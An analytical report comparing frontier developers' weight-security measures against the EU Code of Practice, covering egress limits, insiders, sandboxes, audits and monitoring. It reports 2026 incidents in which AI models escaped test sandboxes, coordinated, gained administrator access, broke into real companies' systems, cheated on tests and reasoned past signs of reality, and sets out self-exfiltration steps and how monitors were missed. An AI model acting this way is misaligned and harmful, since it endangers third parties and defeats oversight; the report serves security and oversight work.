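A thief has several ways to shorten the wait:

- Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually at some cost in quality. The 18.5 days become about 4.6.
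- A large developer has many groups of servers, each with its own copy and its own connection. Taking a different piece from each of ten groups would bring the time below two days, so someone has to watch the total as well as each limit.
- The developer itself has to move weights quickly between data centres and to cloud partners. These fast routes are exceptions to the limit, and an attacker will look for them.
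- A drive in a coat pocket avoids the network altogether.

The thief could also copy the weights more slowly so that the transfer looks like ordinary traffic. At one megabit per second, the copy would take about six months. That would give the defenders more time, and the model would be nearly out of date by the time the copy finished.

In May 2025, Anthropic described its egress limits as "preliminary" and more experimental than its other controls. It expected to reach a point where even an attacker who had significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights unnoticed, which implies that it had not yet reached that point. Setting the limits also required Anthropic to find out what data left its systems and why, which was useful in itself. Anthropic regards the limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which it may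 eventually need to do.

By February 2026 Anthropic no longer called the limits "preliminary" and wrote that they make large thefts slower and easier to detect. It has not published a figure, which is reasonable because a thief who knew the alert threshold could stay just below it.

OpenAI writes that access to the interfaces "is rate limited". This is close to "output rate limiting", a measure the Code lists, but OpenAI's limit could apply to the number of requests and not to the amount of data. If each request can return a large file, limiting requests does little to restrict how much data leaves.

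### Acknowledged gaps

Anthropic's February report still excludes states and well-placed insiders from the attackers ASL-3 covers, because defence against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". According to the blogger's summary, the August report adds that no frontier developer currently meets that standard.

Anthropic also expects the threat to its weights to grow, because better models will attract more sophisticated attackers. It expects theft to become relatively more attractive, too, as it closes legitimate-looking ways to misuse its models, for example by checking customers more strictly. The same applies to its defences against distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. Distillation doesn't require the weights, but a competitor who can no longer do it cheaply has more reason to steal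 them. The argument is plausible, and it implies that a developer with good protection on the customer side should also spend more on protecting its weights.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks ASL-3 precautions are no longer good enough. By August, Anthropic had a model for internal use only, which the report calls "Model 2" and describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Thezvi thinks its theft would be extremely bad and objects that state attackers are still out of scope. The objection is particularly strong for this model. Anthropic has decided not to offer it to customers, so keeping it from everyone else depends in large part on the security of its weights.

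The public lists also have gaps whose size readers can't judge. In the February report, Anthropic redacted some text about two-party control for public safety reasons. In August it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't identify the six. A caveat could be trivial or describe a large exception, and the 2025 report confirms that exceptions exist, since Anthropic was working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Anthropic was right to withhold the details, because a list of exceptions would help attackers, but it could still have said how many of the ten controls apply to every copy of the weights.

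Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy tied each safety level to specific lists of required controls. Anthropic found these "overly rigid" and dropped them. Under the current policy, Anthropic may change individual measures as long as the full set remains at least as robust. The ten controls therefore describe Anthropic's security, and Anthropic commits to their combined strength but not to any one of them. The controls in OpenAI's table have a similar status under its framework, but OpenAI publishes no comparable account of their limits.

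### The 14 objectives compared

Google DeepMind has to be graded differently because its Frontier Safety Framework of 22 September 2025, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares with the Code, recommends RAND security levels. The table below therefore uses RAND's benchmark controls for those levels. Because the framework only recommends the levels, no grade can be higher than "partly matched". Its SL4 recommendation points to confidential computing more directly than OpenAI's table does, but applies only to models that can fully automate AI research. A dash means that the RAND controls already described aren't enough to determine the grade, though Google may still address the subject.

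The grades for Anthropic come from its 2025 report, its 2024 plans, its paper on confidential inference and its 2026 Risk Reports. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework also covers weight protection and may fill some of the gaps. The grades for OpenAI come from its framework of May 2026. Anthropic's text matches five objectives and OpenAI's matches one. Much of the difference is in detail, since OpenAI names several of the same controls in only two or three words each. Both companies' texts are weakest on how the weights are protected between decryption and the end of a computation.

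| Objective | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent unauthorised network access | Matched: "Phishing-resistant MFA", segmentation, approved devices | Partly matched: "multi-factor authentication" | Partly matched: multi-factor authentication (SL1 and above) |
| Reduce social engineering | Matched: keys "bound to specific domains" | Vague: "regular training" | – |
| Reduce malware and misuse of portable devices | Partly matched: "Only pre-approved software can execute"; no rule on removable media | Vague: "device [...] risks" | – |
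| Reduce exploitation of software flaws | Partly matched: "Dependency scanning"; patching only in the 2024 plans | Partly matched: "vulnerability scanning"; no mention of updates | Partly matched: regular updates (SL1 and above) |
| Account for all stored copies | Partly matched: limits "storage locations" but doesn't count copies | Silent | – |
| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Matched: "Only explicitly approved Anthropic-managed devices" | Partly matched: "continuous monitoring, and access controls" | Partly matched: weights only on servers (SL2) |
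| Protect weights in transit and at rest | Partly matched: "encryption", with no details | Partly matched: "encryption (at rest and in transit)"; nothing on keys | Partly matched: key management system (SL2) |
| Protect weights in temporary storage | Silent | Silent | – |
| Protect weights in use | Vague: a paper on the technique, but not a listed control | Silent | Partly matched: confidential computing (SL4) |
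| Prevent physical access | Partly matched: "layered office security"; little on data centres | Matched: "access controls and inspections" | – |
| Prevent unnecessary interface access | Partly matched: "role-based access with least privilege"; no regular check of programs | Partly matched: "limited to authorized personnel"; no interval for reviews | – |
| Reduce flaws and leaks in interface software | Partly matched: "additional reviews on some changes" | Partly matched: "vulnerability scanning", not specific to interfaces | – |
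| Reduce exfiltration of weights | Matched: "limit data transfer rates out of sensitive environments" | Partly matched: "rate limited"; unclear whether this limits data | Partly matched: software that makes copying harder (SL3) |
| Reduce risks from insiders and compromised accounts | Matched: "Requires a second employee to approve access requests" | Partly matched: "multi-party approval"; unclear for which requests | Partly matched: approval by several people (SL3) |

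## Insiders, including AI models

The technical barriers around the weights protect least against people and programs that already have permission to pass them. In the Code, Samwald and colleagues define insider threats to include hostile staff, accidental leaks, and AI models that copy out their own weights.

The definition of an insider depends on access to "sensitive organisational resources", not on employment, so it can cover a contractor, a visiting researcher or a coding agent that runs under an engineer's account. The glossary defines self-exfiltration as access to *or* transfer of weights or "associated assets" from secure storage, so a model that opened its own weight files without permission would probably meet that definition even if it never sent them anywhere.

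The definition covers only accidental leaks and "hostile operations", and it isn't obvious when a model's behaviour is hostile. For example, a model might break into a server only to get a better score on a test. The better reading is that "hostile" describes the operation rather than the motive, since a break-in can do the same damage whatever its motive.

### What the four objectives can stop

The Code's first insider objective is to protect the weights from hostile people who try to get access through work. The Code lists background checks as the measure for this. They apply to employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or might reasonably come to do so, and to those with access to the systems that control who can do this. Including those systems is sensible because an administrator who can grant access to others can often grant it to themselves. The Code also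 requires signatories to give outside evaluators adequate access to their models, but "without prejudice" to this objective, so a developer can require background checks on an evaluator's staff first.

A background check can reveal a false CV, a criminal record or an undeclared tie to a competitor. It is much less likely to expose a spy whose employer has prepared a clean history, and it can't identify an employee who joined honestly and takes a bribe years later. The Code doesn't require repeat checks.

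The measure also covers only people near the weights. The contractors who used Anthropic's models without permission in the spring of 2026 never had access to the weights, so the Code would not have required checks on them. Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of the models available to them, Mythos Preview, was running without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. An insider can therefore use a capable model with fewer safeguards, which is part of what a thief would want, without stealing the weights.

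The Code requires staff training to provide only "awareness" of insider threats, which is weaker than preventing or reducing a risk. Training can teach employees to notice a colleague who keeps asking for access to projects they don't work on, and whom to tell about it. It helps less when the theft looks like ordinary work, and it does little about senior managers, since a junior engineer may be afraid to report one. If the training covers only people, engineers may treat a model's suspicious behaviour as a software bug and fix it without telling the security team.

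To reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, the Code lists sandboxes, such as virtual machines that separate the code a model runs from everything else. A model cannot simply send itself somewhere, because its weights are on the servers that run it, and the commands it writes are usually carried out on a different machine. To copy itself out, a model would typically have to:

1. get out of the sandbox where its commands run;
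2. reach a system that stores the weights, or credentials for one;
3. read the weights in unencrypted form;
4. send terabytes of data to a machine outside the company.

The sandbox protects against the first step, and the controls that stop human thieves, such as encryption, approval by a second person and limits on outgoing data, protect against the others. A sandbox is less useful when the developer has deliberately given a model access. For example, a coding agent that maintains the software for loading weights may need to work on the systems a sandbox would keep it away from.

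The last objective is to reduce the risk of sabotage, which can harm a model without anyone copying it. For example, a saboteur could add documents to the training data that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. For this objective, the Code lists checking training data for signs of tampering. A developer could compare the data with a record of what it had approved, look for unusual groups of documents, or have another model read samples.

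The objective covers sabotage of "model training and use", but the listed measure covers only the data. A saboteur could instead change the training software, the program that scores the model's answers, or the results of a safety test, and the data would still pass every check. AI models may be well placed to do this. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic warns that models used widely inside AI companies could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

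### Anthropic's basic and sophisticated insiders

In version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic divided insiders by their access to systems that process the weights. "Basic insider risk" came from people with no such access. "Sophisticated insider risk" came from people who had standing access or could request it for a limited time. The names are misleading because the categories depend on access rather than skill, so a trained spy with no such access would count as a basic risk.

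Anthropic promised "robust controls" against basic insiders but left sophisticated insiders, and any insider working for a state, out of ASL-3. For models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, it justified this differently than for weapons, arguing in the policy's changelog that the threat generally doesn't depend on stolen weights and instead involves "AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage".

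That is a reason to worry about AI insiders, but human insiders could sabotage a model too, so it is not a good reason to leave them out. Version 2.2 dealt with sabotage by AI separately from security. It required Anthropic to make a documented case that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy now mentions basic and sophisticated insiders only in the changelog, but the company's February 2026 Risk Report still left well-placed insiders out of scope. The current policy adds a plan to collect logs of AI development centrally and have AI check them for worrying behaviour by people and models. It also says Risk Reports will describe what Anthropic's models could do if they were misaligned, how likely they are to do it, and how the company monitors them.

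The policy's strongest language on insiders is in its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that, once models can automate AI research, developers show that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Developers would have to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and for employees who modify a model without permission. The controls would also have to apply to the chief executive. This goes further than the Code, which names senior managers as a threat but lists no measure designed for them. Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendation unilaterally.

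Anthropic has also begun to limit what its staff can read. Since July 2026 it has guaranteed fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, where it previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance. It said that some information was sensitive enough to need tighter control, especially as the company grows. This reduces the risk of a leak, but fewer employees can check whether the company's reasoning about risk is sound.

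### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the grades

OpenAI covers insiders in three sentences of its May 2026 framework. It screens employees and contractors and trains them regularly, monitors its systems for unusual activity, and runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", so they can't freely send data out. The screening appears to cover everyone, whereas the Code requires it only for people who could get access to the weights or to the systems that control them.

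The monitoring could catch people whom background checks miss, such as an employee who turns against the company after several years. But hostile insiders are rare, so most alerts will be false. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, one of whom is a spy, and each month the monitor flags the spy and 1% of everyone else. Investigators would then have to look into about 50 innocent people along with the spy. They could manage that if each case took an hour, but not if each took a week.

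OpenAI lists training data among the assets it protects but names no check for tampering with it. In the same framework, it describes a risk tier for models that can insert "hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review". OpenAI has therefore identified the threat of sabotage by a model, but its public list of security measures contains little that would specifically detect it.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework is hard to grade here because it relies on RAND's levels, which cover human insiders only at SL3 and above and don't address self-exfiltration.

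A dash in the table again means that the RAND controls already described don't determine the grade. Anthropic's grades also draw on its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Objective | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect weights from hostile people seeking access through work | Partly matched: a second person must approve access, which limits a spy after hiring; no background checks mentioned | Matched: employees and contractors "are screened" | Partly matched: approval by several people (SL3) |
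| Make staff aware of insider threats | Silent | Partly matched: "regular training", with no subject given | – |
| Reduce the risk of self-exfiltration | Matched: sandboxes, and clusters that "block all outbound traffic by default" | Matched: "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" | – |
| Reduce the risk of sabotage | Partly matched: a plan to have AI check training processes and data | Vague: training data is a "critical" asset, but no check named | – |

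Both Anthropic and OpenAI match the objective on self-exfiltration, and it is also the one that events in 2026 tested most severely.

### Models that reached outside systems

Several developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. None of the developers' accounts describes a theft of weights. The models were mostly trying to complete the exercises they had been given, but the incidents show how well developers had isolated the models.

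The most serious sandbox failure was at OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes internal tests of models that were supposed to have no internet access. The models got online by finding and combining previously unknown flaws in a service inside the test environment. They left messages for one another, shared what they had found, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Much of this was an attempt to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks the models discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

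Inside OpenAI, the agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. They had completed the first of the four steps a model would need to copy itself out, and possibly part of the second. OpenAI describes no attempt at the rest, and it quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. This was much closer to self-exfiltration than a break-in at an unrelated company would be, because the agents had administrator access inside the organisation that holds the weights.

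By OpenAI's timeline, an agent first got unintended internet access on 26 May, two days before the company published the framework that describes egress as restricted by default. That description may well have been accurate about how OpenAI had configured its sandboxes, but readers could not have learned from it that the restriction was already failing.

An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. Those who led the response to a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant it was, and OpenAI resumed the tests after repairing the affected service. A security alert on 19 July led investigators to the agents. OpenAI was not running its monitors for the models' written reasoning on these tests. It later found that the current version of those monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

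In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so the models could reach outside systems without breaking out of the test environment. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but continued in most reruns.

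Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, and it now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

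Meta disclosed a similar case in August. A model it was developing got online and hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company made a configuration error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's models also entered real companies' systems during tests. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so that case shows more about the model's behaviour than about how well it was isolated.

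### Why tests are a weak point

Isolation failures are particularly risky during cybersecurity tests because developers switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. The Code encourages this. Signatories should give evaluation teams access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, but they must also consider the security risks and protect the tests appropriately. OpenAI found that adding the software and instructions that normally surround ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. A model under test may therefore be far more dangerous than the one customers use, and needs a stronger sandbox.

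The incidents at Anthropic and Meta also show that keeping a model isolated depends on how the developer's partners set up their systems. A sandbox on the developer's own servers doesn't help if an outside tester connects the model to the internet by mistake. Such a mistake matters less for theft of weights when the tester uses the model through an API, because the weights stay with the developer or its cloud provider, but it matters a great deal for others whose systems the model can reach.

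Monitoring can compensate for a weak sandbox, but monitors can fail too. Anthropic tested several of its newer monitors on the incidents, and those that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. OpenAI's result was more encouraging, but a developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning has to allow for reasoning that is wrong or misleading.

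Better-behaved models would also help. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic isn't sure this improvement carries over to real systems, and even if it does, the rate is still far too high to do without isolation.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

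OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it now required stronger sandboxes for code written by models. It had also designed its network controls so that breaking into one program or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. It removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced the number of permissions that are always active.

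OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which its more capable models use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, a substantial expense that a company under commercial pressure might be tempted to reduce later.

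OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In its own posts, however, OpenAI gives both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's expected cyber abilities as reasons for the changes. Both probably contributed, since the incident showed that the old sandboxes weren't good enough and Astra could make the next failure worse.

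Anthropic started a company-wide security effort in April, before it knew about the incidents. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But the effort overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic acknowledges that it had "been largely relying on a single layer of defense" there, namely the configuration of the test environment.

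It has since introduced a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also asked outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation, first letting the model try to escape under close supervision. When Anthropic reviewed recent tests inside its own sandboxes, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. It found configuration errors that models had used, but none led to other systems being compromised.

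These changes go well beyond the Code's listed measure, which a developer could meet with ordinary virtual machines. But the developers mostly just describe the changes in company posts, so neither has clearly committed to keeping them. The Code may still oblige signatories to act on the incidents. Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must reassess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy has been materially undermined. Examples of such grounds include serious incidents and near misses involving its own models "or similar models", so a developer whose models have never left a sandbox may also have to reconsider whether its isolation is good enough.

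## How developers test their own security

A developer can describe a security control accurately without knowing that it is failing, as happened with OpenAI's sandboxes in 2026. Appendix 4.5 of the Code therefore requires signatories to obtain assurance that their protections meet the Security Goal. Four of its seven objectives involve testing through external reviews, red-teaming, bug bounties and staff integrity tests. The other three cover learning of security problems, detecting attacks and responding to them.

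### When the Code asks for an outside review

Samwald and colleagues ask for independent validation of security only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the signatory is the first to judge its own expertise. A company with a large security team will rarely judge its expertise inadequate. ASIS, an association of security professionals, omits this condition from its summary of the Code and presents regular external reviews as an unconditional requirement.

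The Code is stricter about testing a model's capabilities. Even if a signatory's own staff are good enough to run these tests, it must have qualified outside evaluators carry them out unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or the signatory looked for evaluators early and couldn't find any.

One possible reason for the difference is that a security reviewer learns where the weights are and how the company guards them, which is itself a risk. But companies routinely hire outside security auditors. Expertise is only one reason to hire them. Another is that the people who built a system tend to miss the same problems when testing it that they missed when building it, and they have an interest in reporting that it works.

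### What ISO 27001 and SOC 2 examine

OpenAI lists ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits among the ways it validates its security. Both are common in the software industry, where business customers often ask for them.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company seeking certification decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the risks there and chooses controls to deal with them. It can leave out any of the 93 controls in the standard's annex if it justifies the omission. An outside certification body then checks that the company has done this and follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

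An accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company being audited chooses which system the report covers and describes that system's controls. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists any failures the auditor found.

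Suppose a developer requires a second person to approve every request for access to its weights. An ISO 27001 auditor would check that the company had identified unauthorised access as a risk, put someone in charge of the control and reviewed how well it was working. A SOC 2 auditor might pick 25 requests from the past six months and check each for the second approval. If all 25 have one, the control probably worked as described. But an attacker who tampers with a program that already has access never files a request, so even checking every request could miss the theft.

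Neither standard requires the company to name an attacker and show that its controls would stop that attacker. The company also chooses the scope, so a certificate might cover the service that customers use and leave out the clusters where researchers train the next model. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify whether its audits cover the systems that hold unreleased weights. The auditors didn't necessarily do poor work just because OpenAI's own agents broke into a research cluster. That cluster may have been out of scope, and neither audit is designed to test whether a skilled intruder could get in.

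Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had "attempted to broadly align" its security programme with SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. This is a weaker claim than saying it had passed the audits, though it may well have passed them. In another document, Anthropic presents its certification under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, as part of the "independent validation of our risk frameworks". That certification is evidence of how the company governs its AI work, but very little evidence of whether someone could steal the weights.

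### Testers who play the attacker

A developer can base a red-team exercise on the attackers described in its Security Goal. To simulate the outside attackers that the Code requires the goal to cover at a minimum, the developer could hire ten experienced professionals, give them several months and €1 million, and ask them to copy a decoy file as large as the real weights out of its systems. Few people in the security team would know about the exercise. Afterwards the developer would know how far the testers got, which barriers slowed them down and how long it took anyone to notice.

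OpenAI also lists penetration testing and vulnerability scanning, which are narrower. In a penetration test, people look for ways into an agreed system, often with the defenders' knowledge. A vulnerability scan uses a program to search for known flaws. Both help find things to fix, but even frequent tests and scans may not show whether a company's staff would notice a patient intruder.

Red-teaming also has limits, because testers usually can't bribe or threaten employees, and few companies will pay for ten people to work for several months. A failed break-in is much weaker evidence of safety than a successful one is of weakness. Even a company that has withstood four tests could be quite easy to steal from. If a red team has a 20% chance of breaking in each time, it will fail in four independent exercises in a row about 41% of the time.

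In one exercise of this kind, which is public in outline, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, according to the security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The tester found several new vulnerabilities that an auditor sampling the system's logs would probably have missed. Anthropic has since patched some of them. However, the exercise targeted the monitoring system rather than the weights, and one person working for three weeks is a much weaker opponent than the outside attackers covered by the Code.

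OpenAI's framework doesn't specify which attackers its red teams imitate, how often they test or what they have found. Anthropic's February account of its weight security gives no test results either.

### Bounties, staff tests and tip-offs

The Code's bug bounties are for "public-facing endpoints", the parts of a developer's systems that anyone can reach over the internet. Bounties bring in far more testers than a company could hire, but those testers can't examine storage servers inside the network. OpenAI's framework mentions "vulnerability disclosure programs", which give outsiders a safe way to report a flaw. That meets the Code's separate objective on reporting channels, but the framework doesn't mention rewards. The bug bounty in Anthropic's policy pays people to get around the classifiers that block dangerous requests, so it tests protection against misuse rather than network security.

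Reporting channels are cheap and can matter a great deal. For example, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to its contractors' misuse of its models in the spring of 2026.

The Code doesn't explain what "personnel integrity testing" involves. A company might have a tester pose as a colleague and ask an employee to approve an unjustified access request, or pose as a recruiter and offer money for internal documents. The company would then record who refused and who reported the approach. The fake request would test two-party control well, because an approval given out of habit looks the same in a log as a careful one. Such tests could damage trust among staff, and European employment and privacy law restricts how a company can run them.

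Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions integrity tests, but Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in February 2026 the company considered a pilot of continuous vetting for people in high-risk roles. The pilot was one of several candidates for a security research programme, and Anthropic chose two other projects.

### Would anyone notice?

For detection, the Code lists software that monitors all networks and devices for suspicious activity, along with a team that responds to the alerts. OpenAI writes in its framework that it monitors its environments continuously and has incident response at all hours, but it doesn't describe the tools or what they cover.

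Anthropic gives much more detail about one part of detection, monitoring its own AI agents. In February, a Claude model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands made by Anthropic's coding agents for more than 90% of employees. It raised around 10,000 alerts a week. Another model removed common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts.

In a test on 187 artificial transcripts of subtle attacks, the monitor caught 91%. Anthropic didn't test the model that removes false alarms, so a person would probably have learned of fewer. If that model discarded one in ten of the attacks the monitor caught, a person would have learned of about 82%. These figures apply only to actions the monitor checked.

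By August, Anthropic was checking all the reasoning-based outputs from its most common agent tools, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. In one case, an employee's agent was running unmonitored on a cluster with very sensitive resources. It started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were missing. It thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

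thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem, pointing to the cybersecurity tests in which its models had unintended internet access. Anthropic discovered the resulting break-ins only when OpenAI's incident prompted it to look back through old tests. The criticism is fair, though it is possible only because Anthropic published its failures.

### An annual review of procedure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to commission a third-party review roughly once a year. The reviewer assesses whether Anthropic kept its main procedural commitments and focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For example, the reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time and went to the board, without assessing whether the controls it describes would prevent theft of model weights.

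The security standard in Anthropic's 2025 policy required audits, according to the Future of Life Institute. The governance measures in version 3.4 include the procedural review and a regular internal review, but no security audit.

Anthropic has accepted tougher scrutiny on other subjects. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its argument that the risk from models automating research was very low. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review. A similar review of its weight security would be much more useful than confirmation that the company followed its procedures.

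### The seven objectives compared

The grades for external review leave out the Code's condition about internal expertise, because otherwise a developer that considers itself expert enough could match the objective by doing nothing. Google DeepMind's grades and the dashes follow the same rules as in the earlier tables. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic says covers incident response, may fill some gaps.

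| Objective | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent external validation | Vague: "attempted to broadly align" with standards; annual review covers procedure | Partly matched: "SOC 2 Type II audits"; unclear whether they cover weights | Partly matched: mandatory external reviews (SL2) |
| Red-teaming of network and physical access | Partly matched: staged break-ins in the 2024 plans | Partly matched: "red teaming, penetration testing"; no frequency, no mention of buildings | – |
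| Bug bounties for network software | Silent: its bounty is for jailbreaks | Partly matched: "vulnerability disclosure programs"; no rewards mentioned | Partly matched: bug bounty (SL2) |
| Tests of defences against insiders | Silent | Silent | Partly matched: integrity tests (SL4) |
| Channels for reporting security issues | Partly matched: staff can report breaches of its policy anonymously | Matched: "vulnerability disclosure programs" | – |
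| Detection of suspicious activity | Partly matched: "automated anomaly detection", with acknowledged gaps in monitoring agents | Partly matched: "continuously monitored"; no tools or coverage given | – |
| Response to attacks | Partly matched: "containing and remediating incidents"; no team described | Matched: incident response at all hours | – |

OpenAI does better than Anthropic on security testing, though it does worse on the technical barriers. Its framework follows the Code's headings and so names more of the measures the Code lists. Anthropic, however, has published more about how well its monitoring works.

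### Anthropic's self-graded goals

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates, and decides for itself whether it has met them. As of 19 October 2026, the roadmap included two main goals for Anthropic's internal security (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's larger effort is a hardening programme due by 1 July 2027, in which it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. In October it added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres, because it is building more data centres of its own. Anthropic introduces the programme by saying that security depends on the weakest link, but it could complete 90% of the list and still leave the weakest link unfixed.

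Anthropic's central records of AI development are due by 1 January 2027, and it plans to have AI check them. They would address cases like the unmonitored agents. But the goal is titled "Moving toward an 'eyes on everything' state", so Anthropic could arguably say it had met the goal while some activity was still unrecorded.

Anthropic's record on earlier goals gives some idea of how strictly it assesses itself. In April 2026 it began a project to build a small prototype of its work under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical protection. An inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines were due on 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September so that staff could work on the hardening programme. It also wrote that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks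 were feasible within one to two years.

In October, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had built prototype environments, tested how much they slowed work down, and made an inventory of controls, some of which it was starting to use. It now planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", which suggests it had become more optimistic about isolation. It had not focused on physical protection. Only the inventory and analysis were due in September, so Anthropic did more than it had promised in some respects. The update gives no figures for costs or timelines.

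The other project was to prove that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which would reveal whether an intruder had secretly altered or replaced the model. Anthropic reports a working prototype that checks this on live traffic. It also began signing all its internal model traffic, which caught one harmless error. It has renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because, it says, there are several ways to reach high assurance. Verification is an easier standard to meet than proof, though the change may be sensible engineering.

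Anthropic also completed its "World-class internal red-teaming" goal almost three months early. Its automated system attacked three generations of biological weapons classifiers with eight questions each. It beat the best human entry from the bug bounty in 23 of the 24 combinations of classifier and question, and equalled it in the other. This is the clearest result on the Roadmap, but it concerns jailbreaks, which are not the subject of the red-teaming in Appendix 4.5.

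thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic can change the contents of its policy and plans whenever it likes, so that "the central principle is trust". The Roadmap does make changes easy to spot, because Anthropic dates each one and keeps the old wording. This addresses a complaint in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment when developers publish no change logs. Readers still have to take Anthropic's word for what its prototypes do.

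The dates are a concern because Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, but the hardening programme isn't due until July. Anthropic names several other goals that it expects to have achieved by early 2027, including the central monitoring.

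## What outsiders can check

Almost everything the public knows about how developers protect their weights comes from the developers. Signatories must give the AI Office a much fuller account, and it can demand more. Everyone else has to score the published documents, rely on experts' estimates, or work from facts that companies disclose for other reasons.

### What the AI Office receives

The Model Report is the most informative document. Under Measure 7.3 of the Code, it covers the Security Goal, all the protections in place and the reasons for replacing any listed measure.

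The AI Office gets this report unredacted unless a national security law that binds the signatory requires redactions (Measure 7.7). That exception could matter for American developers. For example, Anthropic supplies versions of Claude on Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret work, and US law might prevent it from describing how it guards those copies.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report has to explain why the signatory thinks the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to describe the signatory's security. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office learns how the developer protects its weights.

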